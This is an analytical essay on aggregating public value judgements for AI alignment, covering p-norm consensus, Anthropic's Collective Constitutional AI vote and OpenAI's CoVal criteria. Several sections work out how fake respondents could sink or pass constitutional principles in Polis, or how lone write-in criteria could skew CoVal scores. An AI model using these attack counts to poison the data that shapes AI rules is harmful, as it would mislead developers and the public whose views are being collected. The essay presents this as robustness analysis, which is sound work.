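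Even a designer who has an egalitarian objective may do better with the median if respondents are likely to exaggerate. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) proves that, for points on a line, the median's $U_p$ is never more than $2^{1-1/p}$ times the minimum. No other deterministic rule that removes the incentive to misreport can guarantee a lower ratio. For the egalitarian objective, the bound is 2, and the example reaches it because the dissenter is 7 points from the median and 3.5 from the midrange.

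### Thirty-four countries

The first dataset is the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, and the units are 34 countries. A country's preference for religiosity over "permissiveness" is the share of its respondents who call religion important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The judgements come from what religious and non-religious respondents in each country think of divorce and of homosexual couples as parents. Lera-Leri and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and do not claim that it describes European values realistically.

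| $p$ | Religiosity, countries equal | Religiosity, weighted by population | Non-religious view of homosexual parents, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 |

With population weights, the preferred value switches from permissiveness to religiosity between $p=2$ and $p=3$, and at $p=\infty$ the non-religious view of homosexual parents turns from favourable to unfavourable. The weights have no effect at $p=\infty$, because the largest distance is the same regardless of how respondents are weighted.

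Two countries determine the egalitarian preference of 0.58, which is halfway between the highest value, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. The other 32 countries could take any values between these without changing it. For the view of homosexual parents in the last column, the extremes are Azerbaijan at −0.85 and Iceland at 0.70. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, therefore has half the influence on that entry, while Germany's value has no effect on it.

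Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the drift towards religiosity to Georgia, but Georgia is not an isolated outlier. Nine countries score 0.72 or more, and without Georgia the midrange would still be 0.545, because Montenegro scores 0.87.

The finding that equally weighted countries prefer religiosity at every $p$ depends on how a tie is broken at $p = 1$. With 34 countries, every value between the 17th (Lithuania, 0.48) and the 18th (Russia, 0.51) minimises the total distance. The solver returned 0.504, but the midpoint, which is the usual choice, is 0.495 and favours permissiveness.

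The egalitarian consensus is also not unique. Minimising the largest distance fixes only the entry on which countries disagree most, so the others can vary within limits. For the non-religious judgement of divorce, the 2022 paper reports 0.234 and the 2024 paper reports 0.159, which are equally good solutions.

It would be hard to add a fake country to the survey, and fake respondents within a real country would change its score only in proportion to their share of the sample. If a tenth of Georgia's sample were fakes who all called religion unimportant, its score would fall from 0.94 to about 0.85. Montenegro would become the upper extreme, and the egalitarian result would drop by 0.035. The mean would drop by about 0.003, and the median would not change. Averaging within groups first is also closer to Rawls, whose worst off are a class rather than an individual. But the preference score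 then does not separately represent the 6 per cent of Georgians who do not call religion important.

### 795 residents of one municipality

The second dataset lacks this protection because its units are individual people. In 2020, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Other researchers had used the points and explanations to estimate how each participant ranked five values and which of those values the participant considered relevant to each policy.

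On a scale from 1 (most important) to 5, the consensus at $p=1$ ranks cost-effectiveness and nature at 2, and leadership, cooperation and self-determination at 3. At $p=2$, cost-effectiveness is at 2.14, nature is at 2.53, and the other three are at about 2.9. At $p=10$, cost-effectiveness is at 2.74 and nature is at 2.89. At $p=\infty$, all five values are at exactly 3.

The entries for relevance are simply yes (1) or no (0), and they show more starkly what happens at both ends.

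| Value and policy | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, if the municipality takes charge | 0 | 0.452 | 0.5 |
| Self-determination, if residents generate their own energy | 0 | 0.396 | 0.5 |
| Leadership, if the area becomes a major energy supplier | 0 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

About 360 people saw the first link and about three saw the last, but the egalitarian consensus gives both a value of 0.5. All thirty entries get this value because at least one participant said yes and at least one said no to each. The procedure has broken down in Genton and Lucas's sense, since we can no longer learn anything about the participants from its result. The varied opinions of 795 people were enough to cause this without an attacker.

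Only the mean preserves the share of people who see each link. The median, at the robust end, is no more informative than the egalitarian end on these entries, because none of the thirty links had majority support. The median is therefore 0 for every link, whether 45 per cent of people see it or only three people do.

Moving from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ halves the largest disagreement on relevance, from 1 to 0.5, but raises the average disagreement from about 0.09 to 0.5. The changes are smaller for the rankings, where the largest disagreement falls by a third and the average rises by 8 per cent.

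### Choosing p

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of $p$ to decision-makers and advise them to plot how far the consensus at each $p$ lies from the utilitarian and egalitarian results. In both datasets, the consensus was halfway between the two at a $p$ of about 2 to 3. It practically reached the egalitarian result at a $p$ of 6 or 7 for the countries and 13 to 15 for the residents. Sample size probably explains part of that difference, since in the formula for one 0 among $n$ sevens, the $p$ at which the 0 moves the consensus a given distance from 7 grows with the logarithm of $n$.

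The 2024 paper does include outliers, in an invented example with 25 people. Most of them form a cluster, and a few are far from it. As $p$ rises, the consensus moves from the cluster towards those few. The paper treats them as a minority whom a decision-maker may wish to include. Neither paper considers that a distant value system might come from careless or false answers.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, come closer to addressing the influence of fringe respondents in their guidelines for choosing a method. They suggest $p=1$ for a city budget vote with high and representative turnout, partly because it avoids "over-correcting for small extremist factions". They suggest $p=\infty$ for decisions that matter greatly to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and a $p$ in between for votes in which poorer citizens take part less often.

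When people's value systems are similar, the guidelines also rate $p=\infty$ as a good choice because there are no major outliers. This reasoning holds only if the data are honest. A single fake 0 does the most harm in a population like 99 people who all answer 7, and it adds little where honest answers already span the scale. The guidelines also list intermediate values of $p$ as carrying no risk of bias, although at $p=4$ seven fakes can move the consensus of those 99 people from 7 to 5. A higher $p$ gives more influence to anyone far from the rest, rich or poor, so giving poorer participants a larger weight $w_i$ would correct their low turnout more directly.

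Weights could also reduce the influence of doubtful respondents without removing them, but at $p=\infty$ the size of a positive weight makes no difference in the formula above. Salas-Molina and colleagues use a version that also raises the weights to the power $p$, so they still affect the result. With this version, if the lone 0 has a tenth of the weight of each 7, the egalitarian result is 6.36 instead of 3.5. This helps only if there is a reason to doubt the respondent other than the answer itself.

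The researchers also combine several values of $p$ in one objective. In a test on seven people's views of a Swedish forest, adding the objectives for $p=1$ and $p=\infty$ gave the same consensus as $p=1$ alone, because the total distance was 184 and the largest only 4. They therefore divide each objective by its own minimum, so that extreme views affect the consensus again. If a large number of honest answers are spread evenly between 5 and 9, a single 0 moves this combined consensus from 7 to about 6.6, however many honest people there are. The midrange, which is the consensus for $p=\infty$ alone, would fall to 4.5.

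### Several agreements instead of one

Abia Alonso and colleagues also suggest sorting people into clusters and computing a consensus for each. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. Each participant has a value system and a tolerance, which is how far an agreement may be from that value system. The algorithm links participants who are within each other's tolerance. It then moves each participant's value system a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while also pulling it back towards its original position. It rechecks the links after every step and stops when each connected group has settled on a shared value system.

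The algorithm divided 876 participants in the Dutch consultation into 1, 3, 8 or 45 groups, with more groups as the tolerance shrank. It divided 36 countries in the European Values Study into 1, 2 or 11 groups in the same way. The tolerances came from the spread of distances in the data, because nobody had asked participants how much they would concede.

The split into two groups of countries shows what a single consensus can hide. Eastern Europe, with Italy and Portugal, forms one group and most of Western Europe the other. One group's judgements of homosexual parents are −0.62 among religious people and −0.38 among the non-religious, and the other's are 0.11 and 0.32. The egalitarian consensus for all countries, at −0.15 and −0.08, describes neither. (The paper attributes the favourable judgements to the more religious group, but the national figures from 2022 point the other way.)

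Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much higher satisfaction with groups than with a single consensus, but part of the gain follows from their method. They measure dissatisfaction by squared distance, which favours averages, and compare their groups with the consensus at $p=1$ and $p=\infty$ but not at $p=2$. Smaller groups also fit their members better almost automatically, with a perfect fit for a group of one.

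At the tightest tolerance, the Dutch participants split into one large group and many small ones, often a single person. A lone extreme respondent, fake or sincere, would probably end up in one of the small groups and have no effect on the others, much as if a rule had deleted the answer. Moderate fakes can still join the large group. With a tolerance of 3 points, ten fakes at 4.5 could join ninety people at 7 and lower the group's average to 6.75. Ten fakes at 0 would stay outside the group, though they would have lowered a plain mean to 6.3.

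Within a group, the algorithm averages people's judgements about each value, giving more weight to those who care more about it. Someone who gives a value 90 per cent of their total priority has 64 times the weight of someone who gives it 20 per cent. A strategic respondent could therefore gain influence by claiming to care about little else, unless their stated priorities then differed too much for them to be included in the group.

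How much influence a fringe respondent has depends on how the agreements are used. If each user of an AI assistant could choose a group's values for their own conversations, a group of one would get what it wants without affecting anyone else, and a fake group would do little harm. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest a similar approach to public policy, with different policies in different parts of the municipality. But some choices apply to everyone. When respondents are divided into eight groups, one group ranks becoming a major energy supplier first and another ranks it last, and the municipality cannot satisfy both.

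Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the second stage, combining the groups, to future work. If groups are weighted by size, the fringe respondent has 1/876 of the total weight. Counting 45 groups equally gives a group of one nearly twenty times that influence, and maximin across groups could let it decide the outcome alone. A minimum group size would exclude a lone fake respondent, but an operator could get around it by submitting the same distant answers several times, since identical respondents are always within each other's tolerance. The minimum would still exclude sincere people whose values are too rare to form a large enough group without resorting to duplicates.

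## Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution

Groups of like-minded people can also influence which rules an AI system follows. In October 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, published an experiment in which about a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to work out how many fake respondents it would have taken to change the result.

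A *constitution* here is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an open-source platform on which people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34 votes per person, but their totals work out at 38. (The figure of 34 is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

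Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275, and Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score that is high only if both groups tend to agree. They worked down the ranking, to a lowest score of 0.723, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reported that the public constitution had 75 principles after the researchers merged similar statements, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

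Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by Anthropic and the other by the public. They did about equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Sometimes a single principle seems to have changed an answer. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one, while the public model, whose constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", declined. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often a single principle changes an answer.

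Anthropic does not appear to have used the method for its main models since. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document, after seeking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The announcement mentions no public vote. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a March 2026 study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, which collected their hopes and fears but did not select rules.

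### Multiplying agreement across groups

The group-aware consensus of a statement $s$ is

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

the product, over all groups $g$, of the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, estimate each chance as the number of agreements plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2. Passes count as votes, so an unsure participant lowers the score as much as an opponent does.

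Three invented statements show how the product compares with an average and a minimum.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 55% | 0.765 | 0.55 | 0.539 |
| Y | 75% | 75% | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| Z | 95% | 70% | 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.665 |

The average ranks X above Y, but the product ranks Y above X because Group B is lukewarm about X. The minimum ranks Y above Z, but the product and the average both rank Z above Y because Group A's stronger support for Z outweighs Group B's slightly weaker support. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another agree, losing one percentage point in the second group lowers the product three times as much as losing one in the first. The two losses lower the average equally, and only the loss in the second group lowers the minimum. With a fixed number of groups, the product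 ranks statements in the same order as the geometric mean (Nash welfare).

The product can never exceed the agreement rate of the least favourable group. At a cut-off of 0.723, two equally favourable groups need 85 per cent agreement each, and a group of any size blocks a statement if fewer than 72.3 per cent of its members agree, even if everybody else supports it. This veto is deliberate. *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the Computational Democracy Project's documentation for Polis, explains that a single small group united in opposition should be able to stop a statement, as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

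### Fakes who join a group

If 90 per cent of each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.81. If fake respondents who disagree then join one group and make up a share $f$ of it, the score falls to $0.81(1-f)$, which is below 0.723 once $f$ exceeds 10.7 per cent. With 501 real people in each group, all voting on the statement, that takes 61 fakes, or about 6 per cent of all respondents.

The real experiment was easier to attack because most people voted on only a fraction of the statements. Even if all 38,252 votes fell on the 275 statements that survived moderation, each statement received only about 139 on average, or about 70 from each of two equal groups. If 63 of the 70 voters in each group agree, Polis estimates agreement at 64/72 and the score is 0.790. Seven fake accounts, less than 1 per cent of the participants, could disagree in one group and lower its estimate to 64/79 and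 the score to 0.720. For Polis to place them in that group, they would have to vote like its other members on most statements. But Polis does not limit how many votes an account can cast, so the same seven could lower the scores of several statements.

Getting a statement accepted is harder. If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree, an attacker needs about 50 fake votes in the second group, again assuming 70 honest votes there. The same asymmetry is stronger under maximin.

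Chance probably affected which statements near the cut-off made the list more than any attacker could. The median statement scored 0.70, which was 0.023 below the cut-off. With 70 voters per group, one more agreement in each group would have roughly closed that gap, which is smaller than the standard error of such a score (about 0.05). A second sample of honest Americans would probably have produced a noticeably different list.

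The cut-off turns these small differences into large ones. A statement that scored 0.73 became a principle with the same standing as one that scored 0.96, while a statement that scored 0.72 was dropped. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative: keep every statement and use its score to set how often it appears in training. The seven fakes would then have reduced the statement's weight by 9 per cent instead of removing it.

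### Fakes who form a group

An attacker could also try to create a third group. If 10 per cent of its members agree with the statement that scored 0.81, the score becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Even a tiny group is enough because of how Polis smooths its estimates.

| Votes from the third group | Its estimated agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.405 |
| 1 disagrees | 0.33 | 0.270 |
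| 8 disagree | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 3 agree | 0.80 | 0.648 |
| 8 agree | 0.90 | 0.729 |

Statisticians add such constants to keep a few votes from producing extreme estimates. But the neutral starting value of one half is far below what a statement needs, so a new group that has not voted on a statement halves that statement's score.

The drop matters only if the scores of other statements don't fall too. The researchers selected the top-ranked statements, so a third group that rejected everything would scale all the scores down together and leave the selection unchanged. For the same reason, careless respondents who click at random or agree with everything do little harm. A competent attacker would have the fake respondents reject the target statement, support the other popular statements, and form a separate group by supporting statements that were going to fail anyway, such as "AI should be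 an ordained minister".

The number of fake participants needed to form a group depends on how Polis clusters people. Polis codes each vote as +1, −1 or 0, fills in missing votes with the statement's average, and reduces the result to a two-dimensional map. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts people into a hundred small clusters and combines those into two to five groups, trying to keep the squared distances within groups small. Polis picks the number of groups with the highest *silhouette coefficient*, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. During a live conversation, Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number scores highest four times in a row. Small and colleagues describe no minimum size for a group.

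In k-means, separating $k$ fakes at distance $D$ from the centre of a group of $n$ people reduces the total squared distance by $\frac{kn}{n+k}D^2$. Splitting a real group of the same size down the middle reduces it by about $0.64\,n\sigma^2$, if its members follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the line of the split. With 500 people in the group, separating the fakes reduces the total more once there are about 21 of them at a distance of four standard deviations, or 39 at three. The silhouette coefficient would then tend to be higher with the extra group, because the fakes sit close together and far from everyone else. This rough estimate ignores how the fakes would change the map, and k-means does not always find the best split.

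For most statements, then, adding seven fakes to an existing group would be the easier attack. Creating a separate group becomes competitive only against the most popular statements. The highest score in the experiment was 0.96, and sinking a statement with that score from within an existing group would take about 24 fakes.

A larger or more distant bloc of fake participants could make Polis treat all the honest participants as one group and the fakes as the other. Suppose 95 per cent of 700 honest participants support a statement and only 40 per cent of the remaining 300 do. The statement scores 0.38 if they are separate groups. If they are merged, their agreement is 78.5 per cent, and the statement can pass if the fakes all support it. The attack would remove a real minority's veto without changing any honest votes. The result depends on how Polis groups participants, and The Computational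 Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, part of the Polis documentation, acknowledges that there is no one right way to find the groups.

### Which minorities get the veto

Polis infers its groups from votes on all the statements together, much as some training methods infer groups from preference data. A sincere minority gets a veto only if its members differ from other people on enough statements to form a separate group. If 5 per cent of participants, spread evenly over both groups, seriously object to one rule but otherwise vote like the rest of their group, and everyone else supports the rule, it still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. Fake participants can obtain the veto that these people lack by deliberately voting in unusual ways. A lone fringe respondent is placed in one of the large groups and counts as one vote among many, so group-aware consensus resists a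 single fake much better than maximin does but protects a single dissenter much less.

A veto can also only keep rules out. The organisers wrote 21 *seed statements* to start the conversation and labelled eight of them potentially controversial, including ones on prioritising marginalised communities, protecting free speech even for offensive content, and supporting democracy. None of the eight appears in the public constitution, although one principle touches on conspiracy theories. A principle about adapting to people with disabilities got in because both groups liked it. Minorities whose needs divide the public would have got nothing from this procedure, and a constitution without a rule for them is hardly neutral.

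### What the safeguards stopped

Recruiting through a survey company kept out the crowds that an open link on social media could have attracted. It would have been less effective against someone who already held accounts on the panel. If the panel resembled ordinary opt-in platforms, careless and fabricated respondents would have outnumbered the seven needed above. The researchers removed participants they considered invalid before the final analysis. DailyAI reported that there were originally 1,094 participants, so the researchers may have removed about 90.

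Two screening questions asked which topics people had recently discussed with friends or family and which they had read news about. Only those who picked generative AI both times could take part. In pilot runs without this filter, people had submitted off-topic and meaningless text. The filter stops confused respondents and many random clickers, but not a program with a suitable persona, and if the form accepted several ticks, anyone who ticked everything would also have passed. It also excluded sincere people, so those who avoid AI, perhaps because they distrust it, had no vote on how it should behave. Huang and colleagues expected little bias because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much weaker condition than having both read about generative AI and talked about it.

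Participants also had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could write a statement. This reduced nonsense and duplicates by making spam tedious. But none of the attacks above requires writing anything, and a careless person who wants to write a statement will click through 30 others without reading them, which adds bad votes.

Moderation was the strongest defence against extreme authors. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria the partners had set in advance. It removed hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased and technically infeasible statements, so one troll had little chance of getting an abusive rule in front of the voters. Moderation did not offer the same protection against extreme voters, because a moderator who reads statements cannot see that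 seven ordinary-looking accounts all dislike the same one.

The organisers had considerable power over the constitution. They discarded three quarters of what the public wrote. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that the model could not do so. Editing also changed the meaning of some statements. "Never sexually harass" became a rule about harassing users, and finally an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". Removing duplicates was also a judgement call, and Anthropic admits that keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better. Polis groups participants by their votes on the remaining statements, so a moderator who removes enough divisive statements can also change the number and membership of the groups. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on "benevolent moderators".

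At least nine of the organisers' 21 seed statements are recognisable in the final constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own list. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since only the first voters were especially likely to see them. However, Small and colleagues note that early statements tend to collect more votes. The nine seeds may have passed simply because nearly everyone agrees with them, for example that a chatbot should not endorse torture. Still, the organisers, who did not vote, put more rules into the public constitution than almost any participant could have.

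## OpenAI's crowd-written criteria for model answers

Anthropic's participants voted on general rules for a chatbot. About two years later, OpenAI asked a crowd of similar size what good answers to particular questions should contain. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people from 19 countries, roughly a third of them living in the United States, judged answers to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI used their views to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, then released the criteria these participants had written and rated, along with a rule for scoring a model's answers against them.

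Hitzig and colleagues call both the dataset and the scoring method experimental. They see CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and they warn that a higher score is not always better. Still, anyone training a model on such criteria would need a rule for weighing them. Their rule works like a mean and sometimes gives one respondent as much weight as a group of sixteen.

### Criteria with a single rater

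Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating means an answer should meet the criterion, a negative rating means it should avoid meeting it, and ratings further from zero mean the participant cares more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these additions, so each has only its author's rating.

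After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, with an average of 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants per prompt. If all six ready-made criteria survived the cleaning, about nine of the fifteen criteria for a typical prompt each depend on one person.

*CoVal-full* keeps all of these criteria, even where they conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. *CoVal-core* keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and contains neither for the Senegal prompt.

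In CoVal-full, a criterion that $k$ people rate at $\bar r$ on average contributes

$$\bar r \, k^{1/4}$$

to the score of any answer that meets it. The contributions are added up and divided by the highest total an answer could reach. The fourth root is there to give more weight to criteria with more raters, though with diminishing returns, and the returns diminish very fast. Sixteen raters count for only twice as much as one. A participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 therefore contributes 10 points, exactly as much as a criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average.

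Other exponents would have given very different results.

| Mean rating multiplied by | One person's 10 | Sixteen people averaging 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (number of raters ignored) | 10 | 5 |
| Fourth root of the number of raters | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of the number of raters | 10 | 20 |
| Number of raters | 10 | 80 |

The last row is a plain sum, in which every rating has the same weight. The square-root version weights a criterion by how clearly its average differs from zero, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The fourth-root version is closer to ignoring the number of raters.

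### What one participant can do

Suppose a prompt has six shared criteria, each rated 5 on average by sixteen people, so that each is worth 10 points. Answer A meets four and scores 40 out of 60, while answer B meets three and scores 30. If one participant then adds two criteria that only B meets and rates both 10, B rises to 50 out of 80 and overtakes A, which still has 40. If the same person had only rated the shared criteria, switching one rating from 10 to −10 would have changed that criterion's contribution by just 2.5 points.

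The write-in box also lets a few people outvote many. If thirteen people rate a shared criterion 5 and three rate it −10, the average is about 2.2 and the criterion contributes 4.4 points. But if each of the three also writes a version of the same criterion and rates it −10, those versions subtract 30 points, so an answer that does what the thirteen want loses a net 25.6. Similarly, if sixteen people each write the same criterion separately and rate it 10, it contributes 160 points instead of the 20 it would contribute as one shared criterion.

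The way prompts are assigned limits deliberate attacks of this kind. If OpenAI assigns prompts at random, an account that rates 20 of about 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of seeing any particular one. An attacker would need about 50 accounts to expect one of them to be assigned a chosen prompt, and about 800 to expect sixteen. One person can also affect no more than 2 per cent of the prompts, so a model's overall CoVal score, which averages over all prompts, is fairly safe from any individual's influence.

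Stray bad answers are a more realistic problem. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents are careless or fabricated, they write criteria as often as everyone else, and data cleaning doesn't remove their criteria. With nine write-ins per prompt from nine different people, about 37 per cent of prompts would contain at least one bad criterion. Each bad criterion has only one author, so its contamination share is 100 per cent.

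### Cleaning, merging and choosing four

Language models cleaned the submissions by removing entries such as "+1" and "I like this", along with criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or self-contradictory. This removes much careless writing, but a fabricated respondent run by a language model would pass because it would write clear and relevant criteria. Sincere participants who express themselves badly are most at risk of having their criteria wrongly removed, although Hitzig and colleagues kept many ungrammatical criteria that were still usable. They acknowledge that the models' quirks may have influenced which criteria were judged ambiguous or conflicting.

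OpenAI built CoVal-core by using language models and human review to rewrite every criterion so that meeting it was desirable, merge criteria that expressed the same idea, and adjust their scores. Merging removes the advantage of writing one idea down sixteen times, but it can also attach one person's idea to a more popular one. In the example on basic income, one criterion is that the model discusses whether payments reduce the incentive to work. Another, which reads like a participant's own suggestion, proposes payments that prevent starvation but do not cover all living costs. The core version combines them, so an answer that discusses incentives but leaves out subsistence-level payments might not earn the point.

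The process then looked for up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. This step does not use even the fourth root. A lone author who rates a criterion 10 gives it an average of 10, which a shared criterion can match only if every rater gives it a 10. Small samples produce the most extreme averages, so criteria with few raters will tend to be at both ends of a list sorted by average. How much the merging corrected for this depends on how the scores were adjusted, and Hitzig and colleagues give no formula for that.

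In one of OpenAI's published examples, a criterion that apparently reflects one person's idea determines a quarter of the score. The prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to legally avoid hiring them. One participant wrote a criterion about encouraging job adverts for men only, and rated it negatively. No other criterion in the full list for that prompt mentions adverts, yet a rewritten version is among the four in CoVal-core, which all count equally. The criterion is sensible and few people would object to it, but the procedure would have treated a bad one the same way unless a reviewer stepped in.

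Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants because it keeps the strongest signals. That is plausible for the ready-made criteria, but for the others, a strong signal may come from one person who feels strongly. That person is most likely to get a criterion into CoVal-core if it makes a point nobody else thought of, because reviewers then have no conflicting criterion to prefer.

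### How well the scores predict preferences

A second study tested whether people prefer the answers that CoVal scores highly. It covered 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants, 685 who had taken part before and 297 new ones from 31 countries. For each prompt, they ranked the favourite answer from the original study and two versions of it rewritten by a language model. The model wrote one version to satisfy additional criteria from CoVal-full and the other only to make the answer clearer and more helpful.

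When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, ordering 75 per cent of pairs the same way for CoVal-full and 76 per cent for CoVal-core. On the four original answers the figures were 61 and 58 per cent, but Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies because the sets of answers differed. The scores were also more reliable when the gap between two answers' scores was large.

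So the criteria carry information about what people want, including people who had no part in writing them. The test provides much less evidence about criteria with a single rater, because it averages over 140 prompts and bad distortions on a few of them would barely affect the result. One of the three answers was also written to satisfy the criteria, so the test partly measures whether people like answers that do what earlier participants asked for. A more direct check, which the released ratings make possible, would be to delete every criterion with a single rater and see whether the predictions get worse.

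An average rating is stable only when many people rate the same criterion. On a scale from −10 to 10, if one of seventeen raters changes their answer, the average moves by at most 1.2 points, but a sole rater can move it by 20. The other thousand people in the study make no difference if they never saw the criterion. Averaging also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it averages zero and contributes nothing, just as it would if all sixteen were indifferent.

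### A cap on each person's influence

Most large collections of ratings have this problem, because nobody can rate everything. The median's high breakdown point helps little when an item's only rater is dishonest. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) propose a different standard, *Lipschitz resilience*, which requires that removing any one voter change any item's score by at most a fixed amount $L$. This implies that $F$ dishonest voters can move a score by at most $FL$.

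Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the median has this property for any $L$. If scores are unbounded, one extreme answer can move the mean any distance. The median fails with a single voter, because it equals that voter's answer. It also fails with a million voters split evenly between two distant values, for the same reason that three fakes could move it in the population split 51 to 49.

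Because CoVal's scale has fixed ends, no rule can shift a score by more than 20, so every rule satisfies the condition with $L=20$. The important question is whether a rule satisfies it with a small $L$ even when an item has few raters.

Their remedy, the *quadratically regularised median*, is the number $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n |z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the rating from voter $n$ and the sum covers only those who rated the item. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, in which each voter pulls the result towards their own rating with a force of 1. The added term works like a spring that pulls the result back towards 0 with a force of $z/L$. Removing a voter changes the total pull by at most 1. The spring's force changes by 1 whenever $z$ moves by $L$, so a move of at most $L$ restores the balance.

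If only one voter rates and gives a 10, the spring balances the voter's pull when $z/L=1$, so the result is $L$. If $k$ voters all give the same positive rating, the result is $kL$ or their rating, whichever is smaller. The table uses $L = 5/16 = 0.3125$, the smallest value at which sixteen ratings of 5 produce a result of 5.

| Ratings | Mean | Contribution in CoVal-full | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
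| One 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Four 10s | 10 | 14.1 | 1.25 |
| Sixteen 5s | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Sixteen 10s | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Thirty-two 10s | 10 | 23.8 | 10 |

The lone 10 and the sixteen 5s, which tie in CoVal, now differ by a factor of sixteen. But sixteen people who all give 10 produce the same result as sixteen who give 5, because sixteen people are too few to move it any further. With a small $L$, the result for an item with few ratings depends more on how many people support it than on how strongly they do.

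Regularisation also makes the median more stable when opinion is divided. If nine people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the ordinary median is 10, but it drops to −10 if one of the nine changes their rating to −10. The regularised median moves only from 0.31 to −0.31.

The formula pulls scores towards zero, so it matters what zero means on the scale. On CoVal's scale, 0 means indifference, which is a reasonable default for a criterion that hardly anyone has rated. On the earlier 0–10 scale for whether an assistant should discuss a topic, the same formula would push every topic with few ratings towards not being discussed, so a designer would have to shift the scale first. The cap also applies to each item separately, so someone who can write twenty criteria still has twenty times the influence of someone who writes one.

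### Mehestan

People also use rating scales differently. Allouah and colleagues give an example with four items and two people who agree completely. One scores the first three items −3, −2 and 0, and the other scores the last three 0, 4 and 6. The third item gets a 0 from one and a 4 from the other, although both like it equally. If only harsh raters see an item, it will look worse than it is.

Their algorithm, *Mehestan*, corrects for this in four steps. It first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the example, this gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first person and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. It then compares people on pairs of items that both have scored, to see whether one person's gaps are consistently wider. Here the gap between the second and third items is 2/3 for both people, so the scores need no further rescaling. Third, it checks for a constant difference and finds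 that the second person's scores are 1/3 too low. Adding 1/3 to them puts the four items at 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, and the two people now agree on the items they share. Finally, it takes the regularised median of the corrected scores for each item.

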